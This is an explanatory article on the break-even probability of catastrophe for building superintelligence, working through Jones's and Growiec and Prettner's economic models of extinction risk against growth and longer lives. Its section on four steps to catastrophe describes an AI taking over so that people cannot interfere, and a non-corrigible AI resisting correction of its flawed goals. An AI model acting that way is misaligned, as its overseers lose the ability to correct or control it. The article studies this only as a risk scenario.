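# The Break-Even Probability of Catastrophe for Building Superintelligence

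## What a break-even probability of catastrophe is

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that outperforms people at nearly every intellectual task. Its advocates expect cures for most diseases, much longer lives and an economy that grows several times faster than any in history. Many AI researchers, including some at the companies trying to build it, warn that it could kill everyone. Anyone who takes both prospects seriously has to ask how large a chance of human extinction the benefits would justify.

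The break-even probability of catastrophe is the probability at which building superintelligence and some stated alternative have equal expected value, which is the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. If the probability of catastrophe is lower than that, building has the higher expected value. Published break-even probabilities range from about one in a million to 99 percent or more. The lowest come from the most risk-averse settings that the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner tried in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). The philosopher Nick Bostrom derived a figure of 97 percent from life expectancy in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), and the highest figures come from a few parameter choices in economists' models.

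The computer scientist Scott Aaronson gave an informal version of the idea in *Should GPT exist?*, a February 2023 blog post he wrote while spending a year at OpenAI working on safety. He defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept in exchange for everyone learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions, insofar as those questions have answers. He admitted that his own might be as high as 0.02.

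Aaronson's reasons were mainly curiosity and wonder. For the first time people could converse with something other than a human being, and he wanted to learn from it. He argued that a language model clever enough to be terrifying would also be clever enough to prove theorems that mathematicians can't, and perhaps to supply a quantum theory of gravity or an account of consciousness. He would not want those answers if extinction were sure to follow at once. He arrived at 0.02 by introspection and offered no calculation. The benefit he had in mind was knowledge, whereas the economists count mostly income and length of life. Growiec and Prettner, following the philosopher Toby Ord, use "existential catastrophe" to cover both extinction and futures in which people survive but can never again develop a civilisation.

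### The formula

Calculating a break-even probability requires three values. S is the value of the future if superintelligence arrives and goes well. W is the value of the baseline, the future if the decision-maker does not launch superintelligence now. C is the value of the future after a catastrophe, which in most published work means that AI kills all humans. Economic models assume an imaginary planner who chooses for everyone and tries to maximize total expected welfare.

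If the probability of catastrophe is p, building brings S with probability 1 − p and C with probability p. Its expected value is therefore (1 − p)S + pC. The planner is indifferent when that equals W, and the break-even probability p∗ follows in two steps:

(1 − p∗)S + p∗C = W

S − p∗(S − C) = W

p∗ = (S − W) / (S − C)

The numerator is what success would add to the baseline, and the denominator is the difference in value between success and catastrophe. Most authors set the value of death at zero, so C = 0 and the formula simplifies to p∗ = 1 − W/S. The Stanford economist Charles Jones uses this expression in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), where W is the welfare of a population without AI and S is its welfare with AI. Growiec and Prettner's basic comparison is equivalent.

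Suppose S = 100, W = 60 and C = 0. Then p∗ = 1 − 60/100, or 40 percent. A 40 percent risk leaves a 60 percent chance of getting 100, which is worth 60 on average, the same as the baseline.

S and W can be measured in years of life or in welfare, provided that both use the same unit, because the units cancel. The formula 1 − W/S also requires death to have a value of zero. Adding 50 to all three numbers leaves the full formula at 40 percent, because it uses only the differences between them, but 1 − W/S would then give 27 percent.

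When C is zero, the break-even probability depends only on the ratio of W to S. Raising S from 100 to 1,000 increases it from 40 to 94 percent. Raising W to 90, with S at 100, lowers it to 10 percent. Someone who thinks extinction is worse than an absence of value, perhaps because it would also undo what earlier generations worked for, would set C below zero. If C is −100, and S and W are as in the first example, the break-even probability is 20 percent.

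### The risk one would accept and the risk one expects

P(doom) is a person's estimate of how likely AI catastrophe is. Growiec and Prettner note that people usually mean the probability of human extinction within this century. P(doom) is a forecast, while the break-even probability is a limit that depends on the values of S, W and C. A discovery that made AI systems easier to control would lower P(doom) but would not change the limit if those three values stayed the same. If doctors found a cure for ageing without superintelligence, W would rise and the limit would fall, even if nobody changed their forecast.

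People easily confuse a break-even probability with a forecast. Some readers took Aaronson's 0.02 for his forecast, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asked him why he thought the probability was "merely" 2 percent. Aaronson replied in *Why am I not terrified of AI?* (March 2023) that he had never said so, and then gave his actual estimates. He put the probability of existential catastrophe from any cause in the coming century, including nuclear war and runaway climate change, far above 2 percent. He put the probability that the race to build generative AI plays a central causal role in human extinction at about 2 percent.

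Aaronson's forecast and his limit were both 0.02, which probably made them easier for readers to confuse. A person with those two numbers would be indifferent if answers to the great questions were the only benefit. But Aaronson also thought the same race was at least as likely to play a central role in saving humanity as to cause a catastrophe, and he favoured proceeding with extreme caution. A commenter under the first post had already compared a forecast with the limit correctly. The commenter accepted 0.02 as Aaronson's limit, argued that nobody could reasonably put the probability of doom below about 0.3, and called Aaronson's position inconsistent.

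The break-even probability should be compared with the probability of catastrophe given that someone launches superintelligence. If a person sees a 50 percent chance that anyone builds it this century, and a 20 percent chance that it kills everyone if they do, her P(doom) from AI is 10 percent, but the number to compare with the break-even probability is 20 percent. The literature uses these terms loosely. Growiec and Prettner themselves write of the p(doom) that a planner would tolerate, using the forecast's name for the limit.

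### A single gamble and a yearly risk

A 1 percent risk of catastrophe over the whole venture is much smaller than a 1 percent risk every year for forty years. At 1 percent a year, humanity survives two years with probability 0.99 × 0.99 and forty years with probability 0.99⁴⁰, or about 0.67, so the total risk is about 33 percent. The total is less than 40 percent because each year's risk applies only if humanity has survived until then. At 2 percent a year, the total over forty years is about 55 percent.

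Jones models both kinds. In his simpler model, AI carries some danger in every period that people run it, so the planner can take a few years of fast growth and then stop. In his richer model, all the danger falls on the day of launch. According to *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Bostrom calls a one-off danger "step risk" in *Superintelligence*, and Ord calls it "transition risk" in *The Precipice*. The formula above gives a one-off probability, so anyone who starts from a yearly estimate has to compound it over the years that the danger lasts before comparing it with the formula's result.

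### What happens otherwise

The same S and C can give very different break-even probabilities, because W depends on what the decision-maker expects to happen without a launch.

The simplest baseline is never building superintelligence. Bostrom compares launching it to a risky operation on a patient with severe heart disease, who would also die without the operation, only later and less conspicuously. He objects to comparing the launch to Russian roulette, which treats never launching as the safe option. Growiec and Prettner, by contrast, assume that a world without an AI takeover has steady growth and no danger of extinction. The more benign the world without superintelligence, the higher W is and the less risk is worth taking.

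Aaronson's post gives a cautionary example of getting this baseline wrong. Campaigners against nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s were sure they were preventing meltdowns and the spread of weapons. In his view, they instead pushed the world towards fossil fuels, and so towards today's climate problem.

Building superintelligence later, after more work on safety, is often better than never building it. In the example with S = 100 and W = 60, suppose that a ten-year wait would reduce the risk of catastrophe to 10 percent, but that deaths and lost time in the meantime would lower the value of success from 100 to 95. Waiting is then worth 0.9 × 95 = 85.5, and the break-even probability for an immediate launch drops from 40 to 14.5 percent. This is the launch-now threshold, the risk below which launching now beats waiting. A planner who puts today's risk at 25 percent would prefer launching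 now (worth 75) to never launching (worth 60), but would prefer waiting to both.

A rival can raise the break-even probability. Suppose a careless competitor will launch if we do not, with a 50 percent chance of killing everyone, and that a success on the competitor's terms would be worth only 80 to us. W is then 40, and the break-even probability rises to 60 percent. This holds only if our launch stops the competitor's. If the competitor reasons the same way about us, both sides accept more risk than either would accept alone. Growiec and Prettner list geopolitical and competitive pressure among the reasons why the few people who make the decision might feel forced to gamble.

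### Terms that the calculations share

S and W are sums over many people and many years, and the calculations differ mostly in how they compute these sums.

An extra $1,000 a month can matter much more to a cleaner than to a surgeon. Economists use curvature, written γ or θ, to measure how fast extra consumption loses value as a person has more of it. At a curvature of 1, doubling someone's consumption halves the value of the next dollar, and at 2 it cuts that value to a quarter. Above 1, there is a ceiling on how good a year can be, however rich the person becomes, so wealth alone cannot increase S without limit.

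Additional years of life can lose value in the same way. Bostrom's example is a coin flip in which heads doubles your remaining years and tails kills you immediately. For someone who values every year equally, S is twice W, so the break-even probability is 50 percent. Bostrom thinks few people would take the bet, and that many might refuse even if they were also offered $10,000. A curvature figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it applies to consumption or to life-years.

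To weigh extra income against the risk of death, economists also need a value for a year of life. If workers ask for an extra $1,000 a year to do a job with an additional 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, ten thousand of them receive $10 million in total for one expected death. Jones starts from about $10 million for a 40-year-old American with perhaps forty years left, which makes a year of life worth around $250,000. Consumption per person is about $40,000, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption. If AI brings only extra income, a higher value of life lowers the break-even probability because people have more to lose.

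The discount rate is how much less a benefit counts for each year it is delayed. At 3 percent, a pleasure ten years away counts for about 74 percent of the same pleasure today, and one a century away for about 5 percent. Most people who would rather have a holiday this summer than the same holiday in ten years are discounting to some degree, though part of their preference may come from the chance of dying first. Bostrom counts that chance separately, so his discount rate covers only pure impatience.

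The chance of dying in a given year is the mortality hazard. If a café breaks one in forty of its glasses every month, whatever their age, a glass lasts forty months on average. Likewise, a constant hazard of 1 in 40 a year gives a remaining life expectancy of forty years. A constant hazard is a simplification, since real hazards rise steeply with age, but it lets an author calculate the extra years from a medical advance with a single division.

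The last choice is whose lives to count. On the person-affecting view, only the interests of people who already exist, or who will exist whatever we choose, count in a decision, so the happiness a couple's child would have is not itself a reason to have the child. On the impersonal view, the welfare of people who might come to exist also counts, so the loss from extinction includes every later generation as well as the people who die in it. Bostrom uses the person-affecting view in his calculations and leaves the impersonal one for later work.

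## Jones's growth models: extinction risk against consumption and longer lives

To put numbers on S and W, Jones assumes that a successful AI makes people richer and may also let them live longer. His simpler model is a running-time model, in which the AI poses a danger each year and the planner chooses how many years to keep it on. His more complex model is a launch model, in which the planner decides once whether to launch the AI.

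### Running a dangerous AI for a limited time

While the AI runs, consumption per person grows at a rate g, and each year brings a probability δ of extinction. After T years consumption has risen from c₀ to c = c₀e^(gT), and humanity is still alive with probability e^(−δT). Jones simplifies the timing. The planner picks T at the start and faces the whole risk at once, and if people survive they consume the amount c for ever. With N people, a discount rate ρ and yearly welfare u(c) for each person, expected welfare is

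e^(−δT) × (N/ρ) × u(c)

N and ρ multiply the whole expression, so they do not affect the best choice of T. A larger population increases the gains from higher consumption and the losses from extinction in the same proportion.

One more year of AI reduces the chance of survival by a fraction δ, which costs δu(c) per person. It also raises consumption by gc, and each extra unit of consumption is worth u′(c), the marginal utility. The planner keeps the AI running as long as the gain is larger than the cost, and stops when they are equal:

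δu(c) = gcu′(c)

u(c) / (cu′(c)) = g/δ

Jones writes the value of a year of life as v(c) = u(c)/(u′(c)c). Dividing u(c) by u′(c) converts the welfare of a year into consumption, and dividing by c expresses the result in years of consumption. The rule is therefore to run the AI until v(c) = g/δ.

For the average American today, a year of life is worth about six years of consumption, so v is about 6. Jones supposes that AI would raise growth, g, to 10 percent a year, compared with the 2 percent that the United States has averaged for 150 years. If the yearly risk, δ, is 1 percent, then g/δ is 10, and the planner runs the AI until people are rich enough that v reaches 10. How long that takes depends on the curvature γ.

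At γ = 1 (log utility), v = 6 + ln c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's. v reaches 10 when ln c = 4, which is when consumption has grown by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. At 10 percent growth a year, that takes 40 years. The chance of surviving those 40 years is e^(−0.4), or 67 percent, so the risk of extinction is 33 percent.

At γ = 2, yearly welfare is 7 − 1/c and v = 7c − 1. Jones chooses the constant 7 so that v is 6 today. Now v reaches 10 when c is 11/7, a gain of 57 percent, which takes only four and a half years. The results for a yearly risk of 1 percent are:

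| Curvature γ | Consumption when the AI stops | Years of running | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 times today's | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.57 times today's | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.27 times today's | 2.4 | 2% |

With 10 percent growth and a yearly risk of 2 percent, g/δ is 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so the planner never starts at any of these curvatures. The dividing line is a yearly risk of 10/6, or about 1.67 percent.

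The 33 percent is the total extinction risk at the point where one more year of AI stops being worthwhile, which differs slightly from a break-even probability. Welfare per person has by then risen from 6 to 10, so a planner who could get that whole improvement in a single gamble would accept a risk of up to 1 − 6/10, or 40 percent. Stopping at 33 percent gives an expected welfare of 0.67 × 10 = 6.7, compared with 6 for never starting. So even for the log planner, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction in exchange for a 55-fold rise in income raises expected welfare by only about 12 percent.

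Oddly, log utility also leads the planner to accept a higher total risk when the yearly risk is lower, because the rule implies that δT = 1 − 6δ/g. At 0.5 percent a year, the planner runs the AI for 140 years, until consumption is 1.2 million times today's, and accepts a 50 percent chance of extinction. As the yearly risk approaches zero, the total approaches 63 percent. At γ = 2, the total never passes 5.5 percent, whatever the yearly risk.

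The running-time model also assumes that the economy stops growing once the AI is turned off. *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs* (Houlden 2024), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, instead assumes growth of 2 percent a year without AI. In the case where this changes the result most, the best running time falls from 37 years to 15.

### Launching once

In the launch model the planner compares two permanent futures. Without AI, consumption grows at 2 percent a year and the mortality hazard is 1 percent, which means a life expectancy of 100 years. With AI, consumption grows at 10 percent or becomes infinite at once, and the mortality hazard either stays at 1 percent or falls to 0.5 percent. The price is a one-off probability that every human dies on the day of launch. The cutoff is the break-even formula with C = 0:

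p∗ = 1 − U(no AI) / U(AI)

U is the discounted sum of everyone's welfare over all future years. Jones sets the discount rate minus the birth rate at 1 percent. Deaths reduce the population by 1 percent a year, so welfare counts 2 percent less for each year it lies in the future. One unit of welfare a year forever is therefore worth 1/0.02, or 50 units.

When γ = 2, yearly welfare is 7 − 1/c. The 7 adds 7 × 50 = 350 to total welfare U. The 1/c term starts at 1 and shrinks as people get richer. Over time it subtracts a total of 1/(0.02 + 0.02) = 25 with 2 percent growth, and 1/(0.02 + 0.10) = 8.3 with 10 percent growth. So U is 325 without AI and 341.7 with it, and the cutoff is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9 percent.

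Jones's cutoffs for all the cases are:

| Curvature γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

In a "singularity", growth accelerates until consumption becomes infinite. At γ = 2, this raises the cutoff only from 4.9 to 7.1 percent, because even infinite consumption can raise yearly welfare only from 6 today to at most 7. Jones explains in slides for a 2025 talk, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, that nobody needs a fourth flat-screen television, and that people who already live well need more years to enjoy it.

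The 7.1 percent is a product of two fractions:

p∗ = 1/7 × 1/2 = 1/14

People today have 6 out of a maximum welfare of 7, so the 1/7 is the share they lack. The 1/2 reflects ordinary growth, which would close much of that gap anyway. If consumption stayed at today's level forever, the gap would total 1 × 50 = 50, but with 2 percent growth it totals 25. A singularity can therefore add only 25, out of a total of 350. At γ = 3, the same steps give 1/13 × 1/3, or 2.6 percent.

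Ten percent growth reduces the shortfall from 25 to 8.3, which is two-thirds of the reduction that infinite wealth could achieve. In the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research article *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?* (2024), Jones says that 10 percent growth "would be just as good as a singularity". That is roughly right at γ = 2 or 3, but far off near log utility, where the cutoff is 35 percent with 10 percent growth and 93 percent with a singularity.

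When γ is 1 or less, welfare has no ceiling, so infinite consumption has infinite value and the planner accepts any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this result unappealing and counts it in favour of γ above 1. The cutoff of 93.4 percent for γ = 1.01 is high for a similar reason. Welfare then has a ceiling of 106, compared with 6 today, but people would have to consume more than 10²⁷ times as much as they do now to get halfway to it. A finite rise in consumption gives a lower cutoff, about 65 percent under log utility (γ = 1) if consumption rose a million-fold at once and then stayed there.

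### Longer lives

Halving mortality raises the γ = 2 cutoff from 4.9 to 29 percent, and the γ = 3 cutoff from 1.9 to 26.5 percent. Jones explains that longer life and extinction are "in the same units". Extra income can raise welfare only up to a ceiling, but an extra year of life adds a whole year of welfare, and extinction takes whole years away. A person who faces a yearly mortality hazard m and a yearly extinction risk δ survives T years with probability e^(−(δ+m)T), so only the sum of the two risks matters to them. The summary of Jones's May 2023 lecture at Markus' Academy, a Princeton lecture series, describes the change as trading "lives vs lives" instead of lives against consumption.

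Longer lives alone account for most of the 29 percent. Halving the mortality hazard lowers the discount rate on future welfare from 2 to 1.5 percent a year. One unit of welfare a year for ever is then worth 1/0.015 = 66.7 instead of 50, and 1 − 50/66.7 is 25 percent. If AI halved mortality and left growth at 2 percent, the γ = 2 cutoff would be about 26 percent. Faster growth adds only three percentage points. This is why the cutoffs for γ = 2 and γ = 3 are close together when lives get longer, although one is more than twice the other without longer lives.

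Life expectancy doubles in this case, from 100 to 200 years, but the total value rises by only a third because the planner discounts the later years. Longer lives alone would justify a risk of 12.5 percent if the discount rate minus the birth rate were 3 percent instead of 1, and a risk of 50 percent if it were zero.

The baseline life expectancy of 100 years is also high. Jones bases his value of a year of life on a 40-year-old, who faces a mortality hazard of 2.5 percent. If AI halved that hazard, the γ = 2 cutoff with 10 percent growth would be 40 percent instead of 29 percent, because people who are closer to death without AI have more to gain from it and less to lose.

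These cutoffs weight every year of life equally, apart from discounting. A planner who valued the second century of a life less than the first would accept less risk.

### Low discounting and the birth rate

In Jones's models, a planner who cares more about the distant future accepts less extinction risk only if AI does not reduce mortality. Jones lowers the discount rate to 0.45 percentage points below the birth rate and recalculates the cutoff, the highest risk the planner would accept in exchange for infinite consumption. Without longer lives, it falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent at γ = 2, and from 2.6 to 0.9 percent at γ = 3. The planner has a larger future to lose, and even infinite consumption can raise each year's welfare only to a fixed ceiling. As discounting disappears, the cutoff goes to zero.

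If AI halves mortality, the cutoffs instead rise to about 91 percent at both curvatures. Without AI, future welfare shrinks by 0.55 percent a year (1 percent mortality minus 0.45). With AI, it shrinks by only 0.05 percent (0.5 minus 0.45). A steady unit of welfare is therefore worth 1/0.0055, or about 182, without AI and 1/0.0005, or 2,000, with it. The cutoff is 1 − 182/2,000, or about 91 percent.

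This result depends on Jones's assumption that the birth rate per person stays constant however long people live. If births and deaths are both 1 percent a year, the population is stable. If deaths then fall to 0.5 percent, the population grows by 0.5 percent a year for ever and is about 148 times larger after a thousand years. Most of the planner's gain therefore comes from the extra people.

Jones's second example shows that his conclusion doesn't depend on this. Suppose that N people are born every year, regardless of mortality, and that each lives for exactly LE years with constant yearly welfare u. With no discounting, steady-state welfare is N × LE × u. If AI doubles LE, it doubles welfare, so the planner accepts an extinction risk of up to 1 − 1/2, or 50 percent.

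A planner with no discounting still accepts an enormous risk in this example, as Jones says. But the cutoff falls from 91 to 50 percent, so the birth assumption accounts for much of the 91 percent figure. The cutoff is also 50 percent if one counts only people alive today. The formula depends only on the difference between the discount rate and the birth rate, so Jones's main table would be unchanged if nobody were born and people discounted their own futures at 1 percent a year. If those people didn't discount at all, the γ = 2 cutoff would be about 52 percent. Without births, no positive discount rate can raise it further. Counting future generations is therefore necessary for the 91 percent cutoff but not for the 25 to 30 percent in the main table.

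*Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, a post by harsimony (2024) on the forum LessWrong, argues that an AI capable of doubling lifespans would surely affect births as well, and replaces births and deaths with a single population growth rate that AI can change directly. The acceptable risk then rises linearly with the population growth rate after AI, reaching 100 percent when that rate equals the discount rate. Above that point harsimony describes accepted risks "greater than 1", but the formula no longer applies there because the sum of future welfare is infinite.

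To avoid such results, harsimony gives the planner curvature over the number of people as well as over consumption. If AI raises population growth from 1 to 2 percent a year, the accepted risks are:

| Version | Accepted risk |
|---|---|
| Jones's launch model | 30% |
| AI changes population growth | 52% |
| Value rises with the logarithm of population | 36% |
| Stronger curvature over population | 8% |

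The 36 percent figure is hard to rely on. The derivation for the logarithmic version sets today's population to 1 to simplify the algebra, on the grounds that shifting and scaling a welfare function changes nothing. But the logarithm of 1 is zero, so the present population then has no more value than extinction. With eight billion people the logarithm is about 23, and one more point of population growth adds little to it. For the version with stronger curvature, harsimony does use today's population and finds that the planner requires a survival probability of 92 percent at any growth rate, which means accepting at most an 8 percent risk of extinction. For someone who wants to avoid betting everyone's life on a larger population, that 8 percent is easier to defend than the other figures in the table.

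### How much the inputs matter

When AI raises only income, the results depend heavily on the assumed value of 6 for a year of life. Jones's later simulations in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025) vary the value of a statistical life from $5 million to $15 million, which puts the value of a year at roughly 3 to 9. As that value rises, the γ = 2 cutoff for infinite consumption falls from 12.5 to 5 percent. In the running-time model with log utility and a yearly risk of 1 percent, the total risk falls from 50 percent to about 10 percent. With halved mortality, the cutoff varies much less, staying between about 28 and 32 percent at γ = 2 and 10 percent growth, because a higher value of life makes the extra years more valuable along with the ones at risk.

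Jones calls his yearly risks of 1 and 2 percent "completely made up". They lie on either side of the 1.67 percent threshold, so the log planner runs the AI for forty years at 1 percent and never turns it on at 2 percent. At 1.5 percent, the planner would run it for less than seven years and accept a total risk of about 10 percent. The launch model avoids this problem because it solves for the acceptable risk, which the reader can compare with any forecast. But it assumes that the danger ends on the first day. If AI also left a permanent extinction risk of 0.1 percent a year, that risk would cancel almost all of the benefit at γ = 2 with 10 percent growth and no reduction in mortality, and the acceptable risk on launch day would fall from 4.9 percent to nearly zero.

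Neither model lets AI protect people from other catastrophes. If the world without AI faced a 0.1 percent yearly chance of extinction from something else, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, and a successful AI removed it, the 4.9 percent cutoff would rise to about 9.6 percent. The increase is large because this benefit, like longer lives, comes in years of survival. If AI left the other danger in place, the cutoff would hardly change. Jones's cutoffs for richer but not longer lives are therefore probably too low for anyone who expects superintelligence to reduce other risks substantially.

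Jones says he chose ten percent growth to give AI the benefit of the doubt. His later work gives reasons to expect a slower start. In slides for a May 2026 talk, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, he argues that production depends on many tasks, and that the ones machines can't yet do hold back the rest. Software makes up about 2 percent of the American economy, so an infinite amount of it would make the country only about 2 percent richer. When he simulates AI as a continuation of past automation, the growth rates he marks along the path run from 2 to 3 percent. They run from 2 to 13 percent if every kind of automation improves as fast as computer chips have. His working paper of the same title adds that these weak links may bring the dangers sooner while delaying the benefits. Jones's example is a criminal using an AI with superhuman programming skills to hack the financial system or a virology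 laboratory.

Delaying the benefits lowers the cutoff by a much larger proportion when income is the only benefit. If the launch risk comes at once but the faster growth starts twenty years later, the cutoff at γ = 2 drops from 4.9 to about 2.3 percent. If halved mortality is included and also comes twenty years late, the cutoff drops from 29 to about 21 percent.

### Which curvature the evidence supports

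If AI doesn't lengthen lives, raising γ from 1.01 to 2 lowers the cutoff from 35 to 4.9 percent. Varying the value of life within a plausible range changes the cutoff less. Jones argues for a γ of 2 or more because economists usually assume such values and because lower ones give strange results. He uses 2 again in his 2025 work on safety spending. harsimony writes that γ measured in people is around 1.5, but cites no study. At 1.5, the launch model gives a cutoff of about 10 percent for 10 percent growth, 17 percent for infinite consumption, and 34 percent for 10 percent growth with halved mortality.

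Data on how much the extra pay workers demand for dangerous jobs rises with income could help to choose between γ = 2 and log utility. At γ = 2, someone with half the average American consumption should value a year of life at 2.5 years of consumption, and someone with twice the average at 13. Under log utility, the values would be 5.3 and 6.7. The data also bear on who would want to take the gamble, since curvature above 1 makes poorer people more willing to accept it than richer people.

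Such data can only cover incomes that people have now. Under log utility, the planner accepts the risk for consumption of about $2.2 million a year for everyone, and consumption in the singularity case is far higher. A curvature that fits people who earn between $20,000 and $200,000 may not hold at $2 million, where people might be able to buy things that don't exist yet. The low cutoffs depend mostly on the ceiling on welfare, which is a claim about those higher incomes. A planner who is unsure whether γ is 1 or 2 can't find the right cutoff by averaging the two cutoffs. If the two welfare functions are scaled so that an extra dollar today is worth the same under both, an even chance of each gives an expected welfare of about 337 without AI and 446 with it. The cutoff for 10 percent growth is then about 24 percent, compared with about 21 percent for the simple average, because more welfare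 is at stake under log utility.

The planner's utility curvature, which determines its risk aversion, may differ from that of the people building AI. In the SIEPR article, Jones points out that entrepreneurs may tolerate more risk than the average person, and so be more willing to take these gambles.

### The published figures

The results of the running-time model have barely changed since Jones first presented them. Under log utility, the May 2023 lecture, the September 2023 draft and the November 2023 working paper all have AI running for forty years, with a 55-fold rise in consumption and a one-in-three chance of extinction.

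Jones revised the launch model before the article appeared in *American Economic Review: Insights* in late 2024. Houlden summarises a spring 2024 draft in which the model adds up each person's welfare over a lifetime, then sums across generations. It discounts a person's own future and the welfare of later generations at separate rates, so a planner can treat all generations equally even if individuals are impatient. If mortality is halved, the model's cutoffs approach 25 percent as curvature increases.

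The later summaries differ most at γ = 2 without longer lives, where the working paper's cutoff is 4.9 percent. In the 2024 SIEPR article, Jones says that halving mortality raises the acceptable risk from 4 percent to 25 percent or more. His 2025 slides on the published article put the cutoff at "2% or less" for γ of 2 or 3, compared with 33 percent for log utility, and at 25 percent for γ = 3 when mortality halves. Neither model in the working paper gives a figure as low as 2 percent for γ = 2, so the lower number probably reflects the revision, though it may also be rounded. The 25 percent is close to the working paper's 26.5 percent and, according to the slides, holds even if the social discount rate falls to zero.

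## Growiec and Prettner's takeover scenarios, and what reducing the risk is worth

In Jones's launch model, humanity either dies on the first day or is safe from AI for good. Growiec and Prettner also consider an AI that turns lethal decades later, after it has made everyone rich. They calculate how much of each risk a planner would accept, and how much income the planner would give up to remove it.

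### Four steps to catastrophe

Growiec and Prettner start from AI that does every economically valuable task better than people, and give a probability to each of four steps:

- p₁: such an AI arrives.
- p₂: it takes over, so that it makes the important decisions and people can no longer interfere.
- p₃: its goals conflict with human welfare from the start, and everyone dies.
- p₄: its goals are good at first, but nobody can correct them when they later turn out to be wrong.

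An AI that lets people correct its goals is called "corrigible". Without that property, a small flaw can become fatal. One of Growiec and Prettner's examples is pollution from the AI's operations, whose dangers show up only with time. If the AI's goals took no account of the danger, it would carry on, and would resist attempts to change it. The total probability of doom is

p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

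If all four are one half, this comes to 19 percent. The risk given a takeover is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 75 percent. The limits below all assume a takeover, so 75 percent is the figure to compare with them.

AI could take over without force, because companies and armies may hand it control to avoid losing to rivals that don't wait for slow human decisions. Growiec and Prettner think growth could explode only after a takeover, because human decision-makers would otherwise hold the economy back. In their model, people therefore can't get the largest economic gains without the danger.

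### The tolerable risk in each scenario

Growiec and Prettner measure consumption C as a multiple of the minimum a person needs to survive. The welfare of a year is

u(C) = (C^(1−θ) − 1) / (1 − θ)

or ln C when θ = 1. Here θ is curvature over consumption, which Jones calls γ. Welfare is zero at subsistence and zero after extinction. The planner adds up welfare over all future years, discounts it, and multiplies each year's welfare by the probability that humanity is still alive.

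In the baseline, θ is 1.5 and the discount rate is 3 percent. Consumption grows by 30 percent a year after a takeover and by 1.75 percent a year without one. The 30 percent figure is at the top of Growiec and Prettner's range for the historical growth of computing power.

At θ = 1.5, yearly welfare is 2 − 2/√C, so it can never exceed 2. The published results fit a starting C of about 47,000, which puts people today at 1.99. At a 3 percent discount rate, a year's welfare of 2 for ever is worth 66.67. The small shortfall from 2 shrinks as people get richer, and over time it subtracts 0.24 without a takeover and 0.05 with one. The tolerable risk of immediate extinction is therefore

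p∗ = 1 − 66.43/66.62 = 0.28 percent

One passage of the paper prints this as 0.0028 percent, but the table and the summary both have 0.28.

In the delayed-doom scenario, Growiec and Prettner fix the risk of immediate extinction at 0.003 percent and suppose that an AI nobody can correct kills everyone after 50 years. At a 3 percent discount rate, the years after that date hold about 22 percent of the total value. Because the planner would lose only that share, the acceptable risk is about four and a half times as high, at (0.28 − 0.003)/0.223, or 1.2 percent.

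They also ask how late extinction would have to come for the planner to accept it as a certainty. The answer is 196 years, which is the same result in another form, because everything after year 196 holds 0.28 percent of the total value. The results for three curvatures are:

| Scenario | θ = 1 | θ = 1.5 | θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate extinction: highest probability | 45% | 0.28% | 0.001% |
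| Doom after 50 years: highest probability that nobody can correct the AI | any | 1.2% | none |
| Certain extinction: earliest acceptable date | 42 years | 196 years | 379 years |
| Yearly risk that levels off: highest final level | 1.7% | 0.009% | 0.00004% |

With log utility (θ = 1), the planner would build the AI even if it were certain to kill everyone after 50 years, because 42 years of explosive growth are enough to outweigh a safe future without the AI. At θ = 2, the planner refuses because the fixed 0.003 percent risk of immediate extinction exceeds the 0.001 percent total risk the planner would accept.

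The last row covers a background danger that grows with consumption. Growiec and Prettner also try letting the yearly risk rise with the logarithm of consumption without ever levelling off. They report that the θ = 1.5 planner would then never build the AI. Strictly, this planner would still accept a small enough risk, but it would have to start at about 0.004 percent a year, below the precision of their numerical method. The log planner would accept a yearly risk that starts at 0.9 percent and rises by about a quarter of a percentage point every ten years.

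At θ = 1.5, changing the growth rate and the discount rate has little effect on the tolerable risk of immediate extinction, which stays between about 0.05 and 0.3 percent for growth of 5 to 40 percent and discount rates of 0.2 to 5 percent. Over the same ranges, the tolerable risk for a planner with log utility varies from 5.5 to 91 percent.

### Why the baseline is stricter than Jones's

Under log utility, the two approaches nearly agree if they use the same discount rate and value of life. With growth of 10 percent, Growiec and Prettner's limit is 20 percent and Jones's, at γ = 1.01, is 35 percent. But Jones discounts future welfare at 2 percent instead of 3 and puts a lower value on a year of life. With those two assumptions, Growiec and Prettner's model would give about 37 percent.

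Above θ = 1 the gap is very large, mostly because of the value of life. By Jones's formula, a year of life at θ = 1.5 is worth 2(√C − 1) years of consumption, which is about 430 when C is 47,000, compared with about 6 in his models. An American who consumes $47,000 a year would therefore value one more year at about $20 million, eighty times the $250,000 that Jones infers from what people pay for safety. The formula also implies that life becomes worthless only when consumption falls to a dollar a year.

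People in this model already have 99.5 percent of the maximum welfare that wealth could bring, so even infinite consumption would justify a risk of only 0.36 percent. If life instead became worthless at $1,000 a year, C would start at 47, and the baseline risk limit would rise from 0.28 to about 9 percent. Growiec and Prettner describe θ = 1.5 as realistic. It is close to common estimates, but those estimates don't support valuing a year of life at $20 million.

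Unlike Jones, Growiec and Prettner leave longer lives out of their calculation, though they accept that an AI which lowered other risks would make the gamble more attractive. They reply that natural disasters, nuclear weapons and engineered pandemics threaten humanity with extinction only over very long periods, while an AI without guaranteed good goals might cause extinction within decades. This doesn't answer Jones, because the hazard he halves is each person's yearly chance of dying, mostly from disease, which is about 1 percent even if humanity never goes extinct.

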